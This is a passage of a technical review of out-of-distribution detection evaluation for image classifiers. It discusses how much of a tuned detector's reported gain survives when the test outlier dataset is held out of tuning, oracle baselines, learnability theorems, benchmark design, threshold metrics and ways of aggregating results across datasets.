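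*OpenMIBOOD* offers much the same explanation for its ranking as Krumpl and colleagues do for theirs. Medical images vary less than ImageNet's, with an average standard deviation in pixel intensity of about 0.15 on MIDOG and PhaKIR, compared with 0.226 on ImageNet. The paper suggests that this lower variation may produce more compact features, but it does not settle the cause of the ranking.

Weak classifiers may also explain some of MSP's poor results, since the medical classifiers had F1 scores of only 74% to 82%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that MSP was typically no better than guessing at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images, so its AUROC falls as the classifier makes more mistakes. Classifier errors can't explain much of MSP's deficit on ICONIC-444, where both small networks classified more than 93% of ID images correctly on every task.

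## Holding out whole datasets: how much of a tuned detector's gain survives

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector that ranked first on *OpenMIBOOD* learned its layer weights from the same outlier datasets that supplied the test images, so it might do much worse on outliers from other datasets. OD-test used a third dataset to expose this problem. In October 2026, Lee and Kang measured how large the problem is by tuning the same detectors with and without the dataset they then tested on.

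### Two ways to tune, one test

Researchers often tune a detector on some images from an outlier dataset and test it on the rest. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset, because both parts share the same subjects, cameras and processing.

Lee and Kang compared two protocols:

1. Split the ID validation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and split each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$.
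2. Tune the detector on $A$ and $t_a$, and measure its AUROC on $B$ against $t_b$. Call the result $w(t)$, the reported score.
3. Tune it again on $A$ and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets. Measure its AUROC on the same images, $B$ against $t_b$. Call the result $h(t)$, the held-out score.
4. Average the difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

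This average is the inflation, the part of the reported score that disappears when the whole test dataset is withheld from tuning. The held-out score is closer to what a user would get, since outliers in deployment come from sources that nobody used for tuning.

They ran both protocols on 11 public ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's five outlier sets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six outlier sets. They also needed a reference score with nothing to tune, and used VarRatio. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image's unit-length feature vector to the centre of class $c$. Then

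$$s(x)=\log \min_c d_c(x)-\log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

An image gets a high score, meaning OOD, if it is far from every class or if its distances to the classes are all similar.

### Reported and held-out scores

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over networks and outlier sets. The 13 summary scores include the nearest class distance and the gap between the two largest logits.

| What the detector reads | Numbers fitted to outliers | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
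|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Nearest distance and variance, constant from a validation set | 1 | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| The same, constant from the test dataset | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary scores, linear rule | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 summary scores, small network | about 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
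| All features, linear rule | one per feature | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| All features, small network | about 660,000 | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features scored 98.91% when no dataset was held out, 9.78 points above VarRatio. Its held-out score was 91.65%, which reduced the gain to 2.52 points. It was still the only kind of tuned rule that beat VarRatio on all 11 ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, the same rule fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, six points below VarRatio, which requires no tuning.

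The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear rule's FPR95 rose from 4.98% as reported to 35.32% with the test dataset held out. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.20% to 79.84%, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio.

Contamination is another reason to doubt the reported 98.91%. To average that over five datasets, the linear rule must have reached at least 94.5% on SSB-hard. But some SSB-hard images show ImageNet objects, and a detector that scored those images like other ID images could not exceed 79.2% there. The linear rule must therefore have separated many pictures of known objects from ImageNet's own pictures. Its inflation was also largest on SSB-hard, at 15.1 points, compared with 2.8 on OpenImage-O.

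Ordinary overfitting, where a model has too many adjustable numbers for its data, explains little of the inflation. Lee and Kang fed the 13 summary scores to increasingly large networks, with up to 540,000 adjustable numbers. Inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the held-out score fell only slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

The score $\min_c d_c-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\,d_c$ has a single constant, $\alpha$. When Lee and Kang chose it on the outlier set that OpenOOD designates for validation, inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. This supports the usual practice for detectors with one setting, but the designated set was also one of the test sets in these experiments, so validation and testing were not fully separate. The constant also hardly helped, since VarRatio did about as well without one.

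### Which class an outlier resembles

Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and a typical image is at distance 1 from the centre of its own class and 9 from the other two. One outlier set contains foxes, at distance 4 from the dog centre, and another contains buses, at distance 4 from the truck centre. Both are at distance 9 from the remaining centres. A rule tuned on the foxes may rely on the distance to the dog centre, which doesn't help detect buses. Sorting each image's distances from smallest to largest gives (4, 9, 9) for both foxes and buses, and (1, 9, 9) for a typical image from any known class. A rule tuned on either outlier set then works on the other.

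Lee and Kang tested this with two linear rules. Both used the distances to all classes plus the squared length of the rescaled feature vector, a total of 1,001 values on ImageNet. One rule used the distances in class order and the other used them sorted. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.33 points in class order and 3.11 when sorted. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. The class-ordered rule had the larger inflation on all 17 networks, even though both rules used the same values and had the same number of weights to fit.

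A detector with larger inflation is not always worse. On ImageNet, the class-ordered rule had a slightly higher held-out score than the sorted rule (90.11% against 88.94%), but the order reversed when the rules' penalty on large weights was fixed in advance instead of chosen from the tuning data. On CIFAR-100, the class-ordered rule was clearly worse (76.12% against 80.02%).

The class-ordered rule learns what Lee and Kang call "dataset identity", which can include blur or a particular camera, but also subject matter, because foxes really do resemble dogs. Inflation measures how much of a gain fails to carry over to other datasets, but it does not distinguish a detector that exploits image artefacts from one that has learned only about foxes.

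Tuning on more outlier datasets reduces the inflation. For the class-ordered rule, ImageNet inflation fell from 13.65 points with one other outlier dataset to 8.33 with four, and CIFAR-100 inflation fell from 25.93 with one to 16.83 with five. Inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets available. OD-test always tuned on a single dataset, so flexible rules might have scored higher there with more varied outliers.

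### A length times an angle

For a linear rule, the loss has a simple formula. Let $z$ be the vector of numbers that the rule reads, and let $\Delta_t$ be the average $z$ of outlier dataset $t$ minus the average $z$ of the ID data. Assume that both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A rule with weights $v$ scores an image as $v^\top z$, and the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is

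$$d'=\frac{v^\top\Delta_t}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

If the scores are Gaussian, AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The weights that give the largest separation are $v=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$. Tuning on the test dataset finds them, and putting them into the formula gives

$$d'_{\text{reported}}=\sqrt{\Delta_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$$

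This is the length of the displacement, measured relative to the spread of the data. Tuning on the other datasets instead gives $v=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is their average displacement, weighted by the number of images in each. The separation becomes

$$d'_{\text{held out}}=\frac{\bar\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\sqrt{\bar\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

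where $\theta$ is the angle between the two displacements under the same measure. The loss is therefore

$$d'_{\text{reported}}-d'_{\text{held out}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The loss is zero if the test outliers differ from the ID data in the same direction as the tuning outliers do.

On the ImageNet networks, the mean cosine was 0.910 for inputs that don't identify which class an image is near, such as sorted distances, and 0.418 for inputs that do. If the displacement has length 2 in both cases, the reported AUROC is 92.1%. At a cosine of 0.910, the rule's separation falls by 0.18 and AUROC drops to 90.1%, while at 0.418 the separation falls by 1.16 and AUROC drops to 72.3%.

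The lengths differ in practice, but a set with a shorter displacement can still lose more if its angle is larger. The 13 summary scores had an average displacement of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of 0.18; the measured loss was 0.17. A set of 13 random directions in feature space had a displacement of 0.55 and a cosine of 0.403, which gives a predicted loss of 0.33; the measured loss was 0.41.

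Over 274 combinations of input and network, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.973. The formula is less exact for individual cases, where measured losses ranged from three-quarters to five-thirds of the prediction. Computing $\Delta_t$ also requires examples from the test dataset, so a user can check whether the outlier sets they have point in similar directions but cannot compute the loss on outliers nobody has collected.

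### An oracle that has seen the outliers

Li and colleagues asked how much better a detector could do if it knew the outliers in advance. They took the features of four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID images from one of three outlier sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures or iNaturalist). They then tested it on new ID images and new images from the same outlier set.

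If even the oracle can't separate the two sets, the features probably lack the necessary information. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% "irreducible" error, meaning that no detector using those features can avoid it. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 network they tested. The term is a little strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

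In a second experiment, they gave the Mahalanobis detector only the most useful feature directions:

1. Run PCA on the ID and OOD features together.
2. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gives the highest AUROC on that outlier set.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis score in those directions alone.

This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so their features contained the necessary information, but irrelevant variation obscured it in the ordinary distance.

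The chosen directions did not transfer to other outlier sets. With a small transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 directions selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The angle between displacements matters here too, because each outlier set is displaced from ImageNet in a different direction.

The oracle is tuned on the dataset it is tested on, much like the linear rule on all features in Lee and Kang's experiments. That rule lost 7 points on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-100 when the test dataset was held out of tuning. Part of the oracle's lead over ordinary detectors therefore probably comes from recognizing a particular dataset. This objection is weaker for ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues designed to look like ImageNet.

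### Are classifiers the wrong tool?

Li and colleagues go further and conclude from these results that a classifier trained only on ID classes is fundamentally unsuited to OOD detection. Its training rewards features that separate known classes from one another, and any that also separate known classes from unknown ones do so by chance.

Classifier confidence has a related problem, because it can be low for known objects and high for unknown ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Averaged over 14 networks and three outlier sets, MSP had an FPR95 of 66.5%.

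They also tested several proposed remedies. One is to add an "unknown" class during training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Another remedy is outlier exposure, which on CIFAR-10 improved detection on most sets of new classes but cut classification accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance.

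Even a detector based on a perfect model of the ID data can fall short of the best possible detection. In their one-dimensional example, ID and OOD values follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the ID data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A rule that flags only high values reaches 92.1%, because it does not mistake low ID values for OOD.

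But that rule works only because someone knew where the outliers were. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the rule's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the perfect ID model would still score 85.5%. The example supports Li and colleagues' point that modelling ID data and detecting outliers are different problems. It also shows why a detector that performs worse than an oracle can be the better choice when the outliers are unknown.

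Balachandran's answer to the stronger claim is that some apparent failures come from a faulty benchmark and disappear when it is repaired, as they did after the memos were removed from the training data. But a gap remained after that repair. With memos as a truly new class, the best ID-only detector scored 93.7%, and a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers scored 98.5%. With scientific documents as the new class, the scores were 86.2% and 95.9%. Balachandran found such gaps across 19 clean tests covering documents, text and images, so this answer limits the claim but doesn't refute it.

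Lee and Kang's results provide a better reply, though they did not present them that way. They fitted a linear rule to the two quantities in VarRatio, using every outlier dataset except the one under test. The rule scored 89.35% on ImageNet, only 0.22 points above VarRatio, and 80.60% on CIFAR-100, 0.24 points below it. For these two quantities, fitting on other outlier datasets made almost no difference. An oracle's much larger advantage depends on having outliers from the dataset under test, which a user does not have.

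This reply does not hold for detectors whose features miss the difference altogether, as with the network whose training never required it to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because it gives a network more features that might separate known from unknown. Their evidence justifies distrust of any claim that a detector will catch every new class, but it does not show that ID-only scores are useless. VarRatio's 93.82% on ImageNet's far-OOD data suggests that they can be useful.

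### What ID data alone can guarantee

Theoretical results are similarly mixed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if the ID and OOD sources are unrestricted, no algorithm trained only on ID data can approach the best possible detector for every combination of sources as its training set grows.

Overlap between the sources is one reason. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the outliers all fall between 2 and 3 in one case and between 7 and 8 in another. In each case, the best detector flags only the interval that contains the outliers, which catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10% of ID values. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which interval to flag.

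A better threshold would not fix this, because a score that ranks values between 2 and 3 as most OOD has an AUROC of 95% in the first case and 45% in the second. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to AUROC and proved impossibility results for it too.

Separate sources do not guarantee that detection is learnable either. A finite training set always leaves gaps, and an algorithm cannot determine whether a gap contains unseen ID images or outliers. The 2022 paper proved that detection can remain unlearnable in this case for many kinds of detector. For standard fully connected networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a 32×32 colour image has $256^{3072}$ possible values, so meeting it helps little in practice.

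Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that separation alone is insufficient, even when any kind of detector is allowed and the required sample size may depend on the ID source. They also found that it is sufficient for every possible outlier to be more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input.

Their general method accepts an input only if no source consistent with the training data could have produced it as an outlier. Under the distance condition, this becomes a nearest-neighbour rule. With $x_{(1)}$ the nearest training example,

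$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } \lVert x-x_{(1)}\rVert>\tau$$

The rule never accepts an outlier, because no outlier lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It may reject ID inputs at first, but it rejects fewer as the training examples fill in the ID region. If that region has a limited size, one sample size is enough for every ID source. That sample size can be very large for images, because they have many dimensions.

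The theorem therefore supports a simple detector for far-OOD data, provided that distance is measured in a space where the outliers are far away. According to the paper, a suitably trained network's features may provide such a space. In the experiment with dogs and cats, however, the two animals' features overlapped almost entirely, so no positive $\tau$ separated them.

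## What an evaluation across easy and hard problems requires

Image size, the number of classes, the backbone and the outliers all change between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, so a drop in a detector's score from one to the other can't be attributed to any single factor. A small laboratory can look for the cause by changing one factor at a time on small images.

The relationship between classification accuracy and out-of-distribution detection can depend on how else the models differ. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 525 public ImageNet classifiers of many designs, using MSP as the detector. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.65. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only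 in their training recipe, and the correlation was 0.04. It was 0.38 among models less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 and slightly negative among the rest. The two studies also used different detectors and outliers, so network design may not explain the whole difference. Still, the correlation across mixed designs is a poor guide to how a better training recipe will affect detection for one network.

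### A sample grid

The grid below uses ImageNet photographs. Each row changes one factor and leaves the others at the centre setting.

| Factor | Alternative | Centre | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
| Number of classes, with 20,000 training images in total | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Training images, with 50 classes | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Backbone | small transformer | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
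| Closeness of outliers | far | middle | near |

The first four rows give nine settings, and repeating each three times requires 27 trained classifiers. Every combination of those four factors would require 243. Varying the closeness of the outliers requires no extra training, because one network can score all the outlier sets. With four sets at each level of closeness, each network is tested on 12 sets.

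Each repeat uses new random starting weights and a new draw of classes, since some classes are much easier than others. Within a repeat, every image size uses the same classes, and the 20-class set is a subset of the 50-class set, which is a subset of the 200-class set.

When the total number of images is fixed, adding classes leaves fewer images in each, so a drop in performance at 200 classes could come from having fewer images per class rather than from greater variety. The third row helps check this. Both 20,000 images in 200 classes and 5,000 images in 50 classes give 100 images per class, so the number per class cannot explain a difference between those two settings.

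Testing whether two factors make each other's effects worse requires changing both at once. One extra setting, with 128×128 images and 200 classes, does this and requires three more classifiers. If larger images alone lower a detector's score by 4 points and more classes alone lower it by 6, both together should lower it by about 10. A drop of 20 would mean that the two factors interact.

### The steps

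1. Use only photographs at least 128 pixels wide, and shrink them all with the same program, so that blur from enlargement can't give outliers away.
2. Look through the outlier images and remove any that show a known class, because a detector that accepts such an image is right.
3. Sort the outlier sets into near, middle and far before running any detector.
4. Write down the baselines, the metrics and the smallest difference that would matter, such as one point of AUROC. With hundreds of comparisons, some will favour the new detector by luck.
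5. Tune every detector on a thirteenth outlier set from a separate source. Lee and Kang borrow the term "oracle selection" for any choice that uses the test data. It comes from research on domain generalization, where two researchers proposed that results obtained this way should carry a disclaimer.
6. Set one threshold for each detector on each trained network, using held-out ID images, and keep it for all 12 outlier sets. A user has only one threshold and does not know which outliers will come.
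7. Publish the score for every setting, outlier set and repeat, so that readers can form their own averages.

### Baselines, and what a tie means

Six baselines cost little and cover different explanations for a high score.

| Baseline | What it reads | What a tie with the new detector suggests about the test |
|---|---|---|
| File size | the compressed image | a difference in complexity is enough |
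| Nearest neighbours | raw pixels | it needs no learned features |
| Kernel density estimation | raw pixels | distance from the average image may be enough |
| Autoencoder | raw pixels | it needs no class labels |
| MSP | the classifier's outputs | the classifier's own confidence is enough |
| Nearest neighbours | the classifier's features | the features matter more than the new scoring rule |

Four detectors need a classifier: MSP, feature neighbours, an oracle and, if it is post-hoc, the new detector. On 27 networks and 12 outlier sets, they give 1,296 AUROC values. The other four don't depend on the backbone, so they need only 21 of the 27 runs and give 1,008 more values. Of these four, only the autoencoder requires training a network.

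If a file-size rule treats small files as OOD, an AUROC of 8% is as much of a warning as 92%, because a user who knew the OOD files were larger could reverse the rule and reach 92%.

The new detector can match file size's AUROC without responding to complexity. A laboratory can test this by pairing each ID image with an outlier of nearly the same file size and recomputing AUROC on the pairs. If the new detector keeps its score while file size's AUROC drops to 50%, the detector must use something other than file size.

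A claim that two detectors are tied also needs evidence. They may differ by several points even if a test on three outlier sets finds no significant difference, so the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie within the margin from step 4.

The oracle, a linear classifier trained on half of each outlier set, is an upper reference. If the new detector scores 80% and the oracle 82%, a better scoring rule for the same features would probably add little, and the laboratory should try another backbone. If the oracle scores 99%, the features separate the two sets, but 99% is not a realistic target without training on outliers from the test dataset.

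### Four ways to grade closeness

The easiest way to measure how close OOD classes are to ID classes needs only their names. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) used a scene classifier and compared ImageNet's class names with scene names in WordNet. They counted the 56, 90 or 140 closest classes as ID, because labelling a picture of a bed "bedroom" is hardly a mistake. MSP's AUROC was 94.8% against house numbers, 64.4% against ImageNet without the shared classes, and 62.3% with 140 classes moved to the ID side.

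The moved pictures joined the ID test data, though the scene classifier had never trained on them. This would explain the last drop, even though moving the closest classes should leave outliers that are easier to detect. To vary closeness alone, a laboratory should keep the ID data fixed and sort only the outliers.

The grading method also affected the ranking. With 140 classes moved, a one-class SVM on the network's features beat Max-Logit, 69.5% to 66.3%. When people sorted the classes by hand and a second scene collection was added, Max-Logit led 75.9% to 67.5%. Word distance also misses visual resemblance. The scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, probably because they are round.

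Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead generated near outliers. They trained a generative network to make images that look like ID images but on which several classifiers disagree. With $p_t$ the class probabilities from classifier $t$ and $H$ the entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is, the disagreement among $T$ classifiers is

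$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

If one classifier is certain an image shows a dog and another is certain it shows a cat, their average prediction is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each classifier's own prediction has zero entropy, so their disagreement, which is the difference, is 1 bit. If both classifiers are evenly split between dog and cat, the average and individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero.

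The generated images were harder than the usual tests. A large vision transformer's AUROC was 84.7% on them, against 91.4% on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that fooled a ResNet-50. The harder test left more room for improvement, but the four transformers in the ImageNet test ranked in the same order on both sets. Many of the generated images are jumbled patches of known objects, which may be a poor stand-in for new classes. Disagreement between classifiers is itself an OOD score, so selecting images by it may also favour detectors that use it.

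Yoon and colleagues searched for outliers that a particular detector misses. Their program varies the colour or position of a house number, or generates new house numbers, to find the image that the detector rates as most in-distribution (ID). The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. CSI combines several scores from a network trained without labels.

| Detector | Ordinary SVHN images | Worst colour changes found | Worst generated images found |
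|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | 99.3 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

The ordinary test barely separates these detectors, but the search does. The search shows how badly a detector can fail but not how often, so a detector with one rare weakness can look as bad as one with many. A detector that does well may still have weaknesses that the search missed.

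Galil and colleagues measured difficulty separately for each classifier. They took classes from ImageNet-21K that do not overlap with ImageNet-1K and averaged the classifier's confidence over 150 images of each. They sorted the classes by this average, formed overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, and picked 11 groups ranging from the easiest (severity 0) to the hardest (severity 10). They tested on 50 other images of each class.

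Most classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so closeness depends on the network as well as on the outlier. Viceroy butterflies were one exception, because every classifier labelled more than half of their pictures as monarchs, which look almost identical.

Setting difficulty levels separately for each classifier makes comparisons awkward, because two classifiers at severity 5 face different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that classifiers can still be compared at severity 10, the hardest level. If classifier A does better on its own hardest group than B does on B's, then A must also beat B on B's hardest group, because A does at least as well there as on its own hardest group.

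That argument holds only if the group with the highest average confidence also has the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose every ID image gets a confidence of 0.90. If all the outliers in one group get 0.85, that group's AUROC is 100%. If half the outliers in another group get 0.95 and half get 0.15, that group's average confidence is only 0.55, but its AUROC is 50%.

### Why detector scores should not define "hard"

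Suppose detectors A and B each miss 200 of 1,000 outliers, independently of each other. If a laboratory uses the 200 that A missed as the hard set, A catches none of them and B catches about 160, even though the two detectors are equally good.

ImageNet-O has this flaw. Its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to known classes, and the ResNet-50 did worse on them than every other classifier Galil and colleagues tested. OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet has the same flaw in a milder form, because it is spread over many detectors.

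Grading difficulty with a network and detector that are not being compared helps, though different networks often make the same mistakes. For the grid, it is safest to have people sort the outlier classes by what the images show, using WordNet distances for a first sort. Outliers found by search are useful as a separate stress test.

### Metrics at a fixed threshold

Humblot-Renaux et al. object that two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the ID and OOD scores and the other leaves a gap so small that a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. They propose AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, which requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images accepted over all thresholds, so a lower value is better.

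The area under the share of ID scores above each threshold is simply the average ID score, and the other area is 1 minus the average OOD score. AUTC therefore reduces to

$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1+\bar s_{\text{ID}}-\bar s_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

AUTC is sensitive to the scale of the scores, a limitation that Humblot-Renaux et al. acknowledge. If all ID images score 0.1 and all OOD images score 0.3, AUTC is 0.40. Dividing every score by 0.3 lowers AUTC to 0.17, even though dividing the threshold by 0.3 as well would leave every decision unchanged.

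AUTC can also rank detectors differently from FPR95 and AUROC. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and TinyImageNet as the outliers, ODIN had a better FPR95 (4.3%) than SNGP (14.1%), a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. ODIN also had a better AUROC, but its AUTC was worse, at 33.6% against 26.4%. AUTC is therefore a doubtful way to rank detectors whose scores have different scales.

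Their advice to use one threshold for all outlier sets matters more. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of TinyImageNet images but 50.9% of house-number images. When they set the threshold using CIFAR-100 as the tuning outliers, ODIN accepted 17.0% of house-number images but flagged 19.6% of ID images as outliers. Setting the threshold on ID images lets a user control the false alarm rate directly.

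An evaluation should also measure a detector's effect on the whole system. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, count separately whether a monitor recognised an outlier and whether it prevented a wrong answer. If a detector flags 100 ID images, 60 of which the classifier had mislabelled, OOD metrics record 100 false alarms, even though 60 of them prevented an error. Ferreira and colleagues also measure time and memory. On their 79 test sets, which covered new classes, noise, sensor faults, changed conditions and adversarial images, the three monitors they tried were no more accurate than a random one.

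### How many images, runs and datasets

Measuring FPR99 requires many ID images. The threshold that accepts 99% of 1,000 images falls just below the ten highest scores, so about ten images determine it. With 100,000 images, about 1,000 images determine it.

A threshold set to reject 1% of a sample of 1,000 ID images could reject anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7% of future ID images (95% interval). With 100,000 images, the range is 0.94% to 1.06%. Suppose ID and OOD scores are Gaussian with means 0 and 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The true FPR99 is then 63%, but a threshold set on 1,000 images could accept anywhere from 55% to 72% of outliers, compared with 62% to 64% for one set on 100,000. Zhang and colleagues hold out 1,000 ID images for validation on CIFAR-10, which is too few to set this threshold.

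Results also vary between training runs. If this variation is Gaussian, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs, and about 1.2 with five. An evaluation should test all post-hoc detectors on the same trained networks and compare them run by run, which cancels most of this variation.

The choice of outlier sets usually matters more than the number of images in them. A share $p$ measured on $n$ outliers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Rozumnyi and colleagues found no FPR95 below 51% on their 655 relabelled images, so the standard error is at most 2 percentage points. With their strongest network, the best FPR95 on NINCO was about a quarter as high as on those images.

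An interval over datasets takes this into account. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROC for feature-based nearest neighbours and ASH on six outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

| Outlier set | Nearest neighbours | ASH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.73 | 74.11 | 15.62 |
| TinyImageNet | 91.56 | 76.44 | 15.12 |
| MNIST | 94.26 | 83.16 | 11.10 |
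| SVHN | 92.67 | 73.46 | 19.21 |
| Textures | 93.16 | 77.45 | 15.71 |
| Places365 | 91.77 | 79.89 | 11.88 |

The average difference is 14.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 across the six sets, which gives a 95% interval of 11.7 to 17.9 points. This interval is too narrow because the calculation assumes the six sets are a random sample of all possible outliers, when researchers chose them mainly because they were available.

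### Averages, ranks and worst cases

Which detector ranks first can depend on how the results are combined. The table gives near-OOD AUROC scores, in percent, from Zhang and colleagues, along with three ways of combining them. The ranks compare only the three detectors in the table.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average | Average rank | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
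| MSP | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 82.46 | 1.67 | 76.02 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 81.10 | 2.33 | 71.10 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 78.61 | 2.00 | 75.27 |

Nearest neighbours have a better average than ASH but a worse average rank. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so ASH's 0.8-point lead on ImageNet-200 counts as much as its 15.4-point deficit on CIFAR-10. MSP comes first on all three summaries, although it wins on only one dataset.

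An average also depends on its weights. If only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K count, and ImageNet-1K has weight $w$, the lead of nearest neighbours over ASH is

$$15.37\,(1-w)-7.07\,w$$

This reaches zero at $w=15.37/22.44$, or about 68.5%, so nearest neighbours have the better average unless ImageNet-1K gets more than that share of the weight. Someone who plans to use a detector on varied photographs could reasonably give ImageNet-1K all the weight. A paper that reports an average should also report the weights at which its conclusion would change.

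A detector's lowest score across datasets is a suitable measure for uses where any failure is serious, but it depends on a single dataset. If that dataset contains unnoticed in-distribution (ID) images, they can determine how detectors rank. The lowest score also tends to fall as evaluators add datasets, so it is comparable only between detectors tested on the same datasets.

Averaging over severity levels can also hide a weakness. The best CLIP model that Galil and colleagues tested had a higher average AUROC across the 11 levels than 96% of the other classifiers, but its AUROC at the hardest level was below the median.

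### Small benchmarks as screening tests

Recalcati and colleagues found CIFAR-10 in 87% of 63 papers on OOD detection from 2015 to 2021. Its small size helps explain its popularity, since one pass through ImageNet-1K's training images at 224×224 pixels processes about 1,200 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10's.

A test that needs little compute is useful if it predicts the results of one that needs more. Zhang and colleagues report near-OOD AUROC for 19 post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The rank correlation with the ImageNet-1K results is only 0.28 for CIFAR-10, but 0.83 for ImageNet-200. The second figure overstates how well a smaller benchmark predicts a larger one, because the two share their outlier sets and ImageNet-200's classes are part of ImageNet-1K.

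The severity levels show a similar pattern when the detector is fixed and the classifier changes. The classifiers' ranking at severity 0 correlated at 0.97 with their ranking at severity 1, but at only 0.38 with their ranking at severity 10.

A test on CIFAR-10 can still rule out detectors that clearly fail. Dropping every detector that scored more than 20 points below MSP on CIFAR-10 would have removed three of the 19, and none of them ranked above thirteenth on ImageNet-1K. A 10-point cutoff would also have removed ASH, which ranked first on ImageNet-1K.

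One of the three failures was the Gram-matrix detector, which did much better on small images after other researchers rewrote its code. A very low score on a small benchmark is therefore a reason to check the implementation before abandoning the method. Finding such a fault takes far less compute on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K. Detectors that pass can move to a middle-sized test such as ImageNet-200 or the grid above, and only the claims that hold there need the full ImageNet-1K run.
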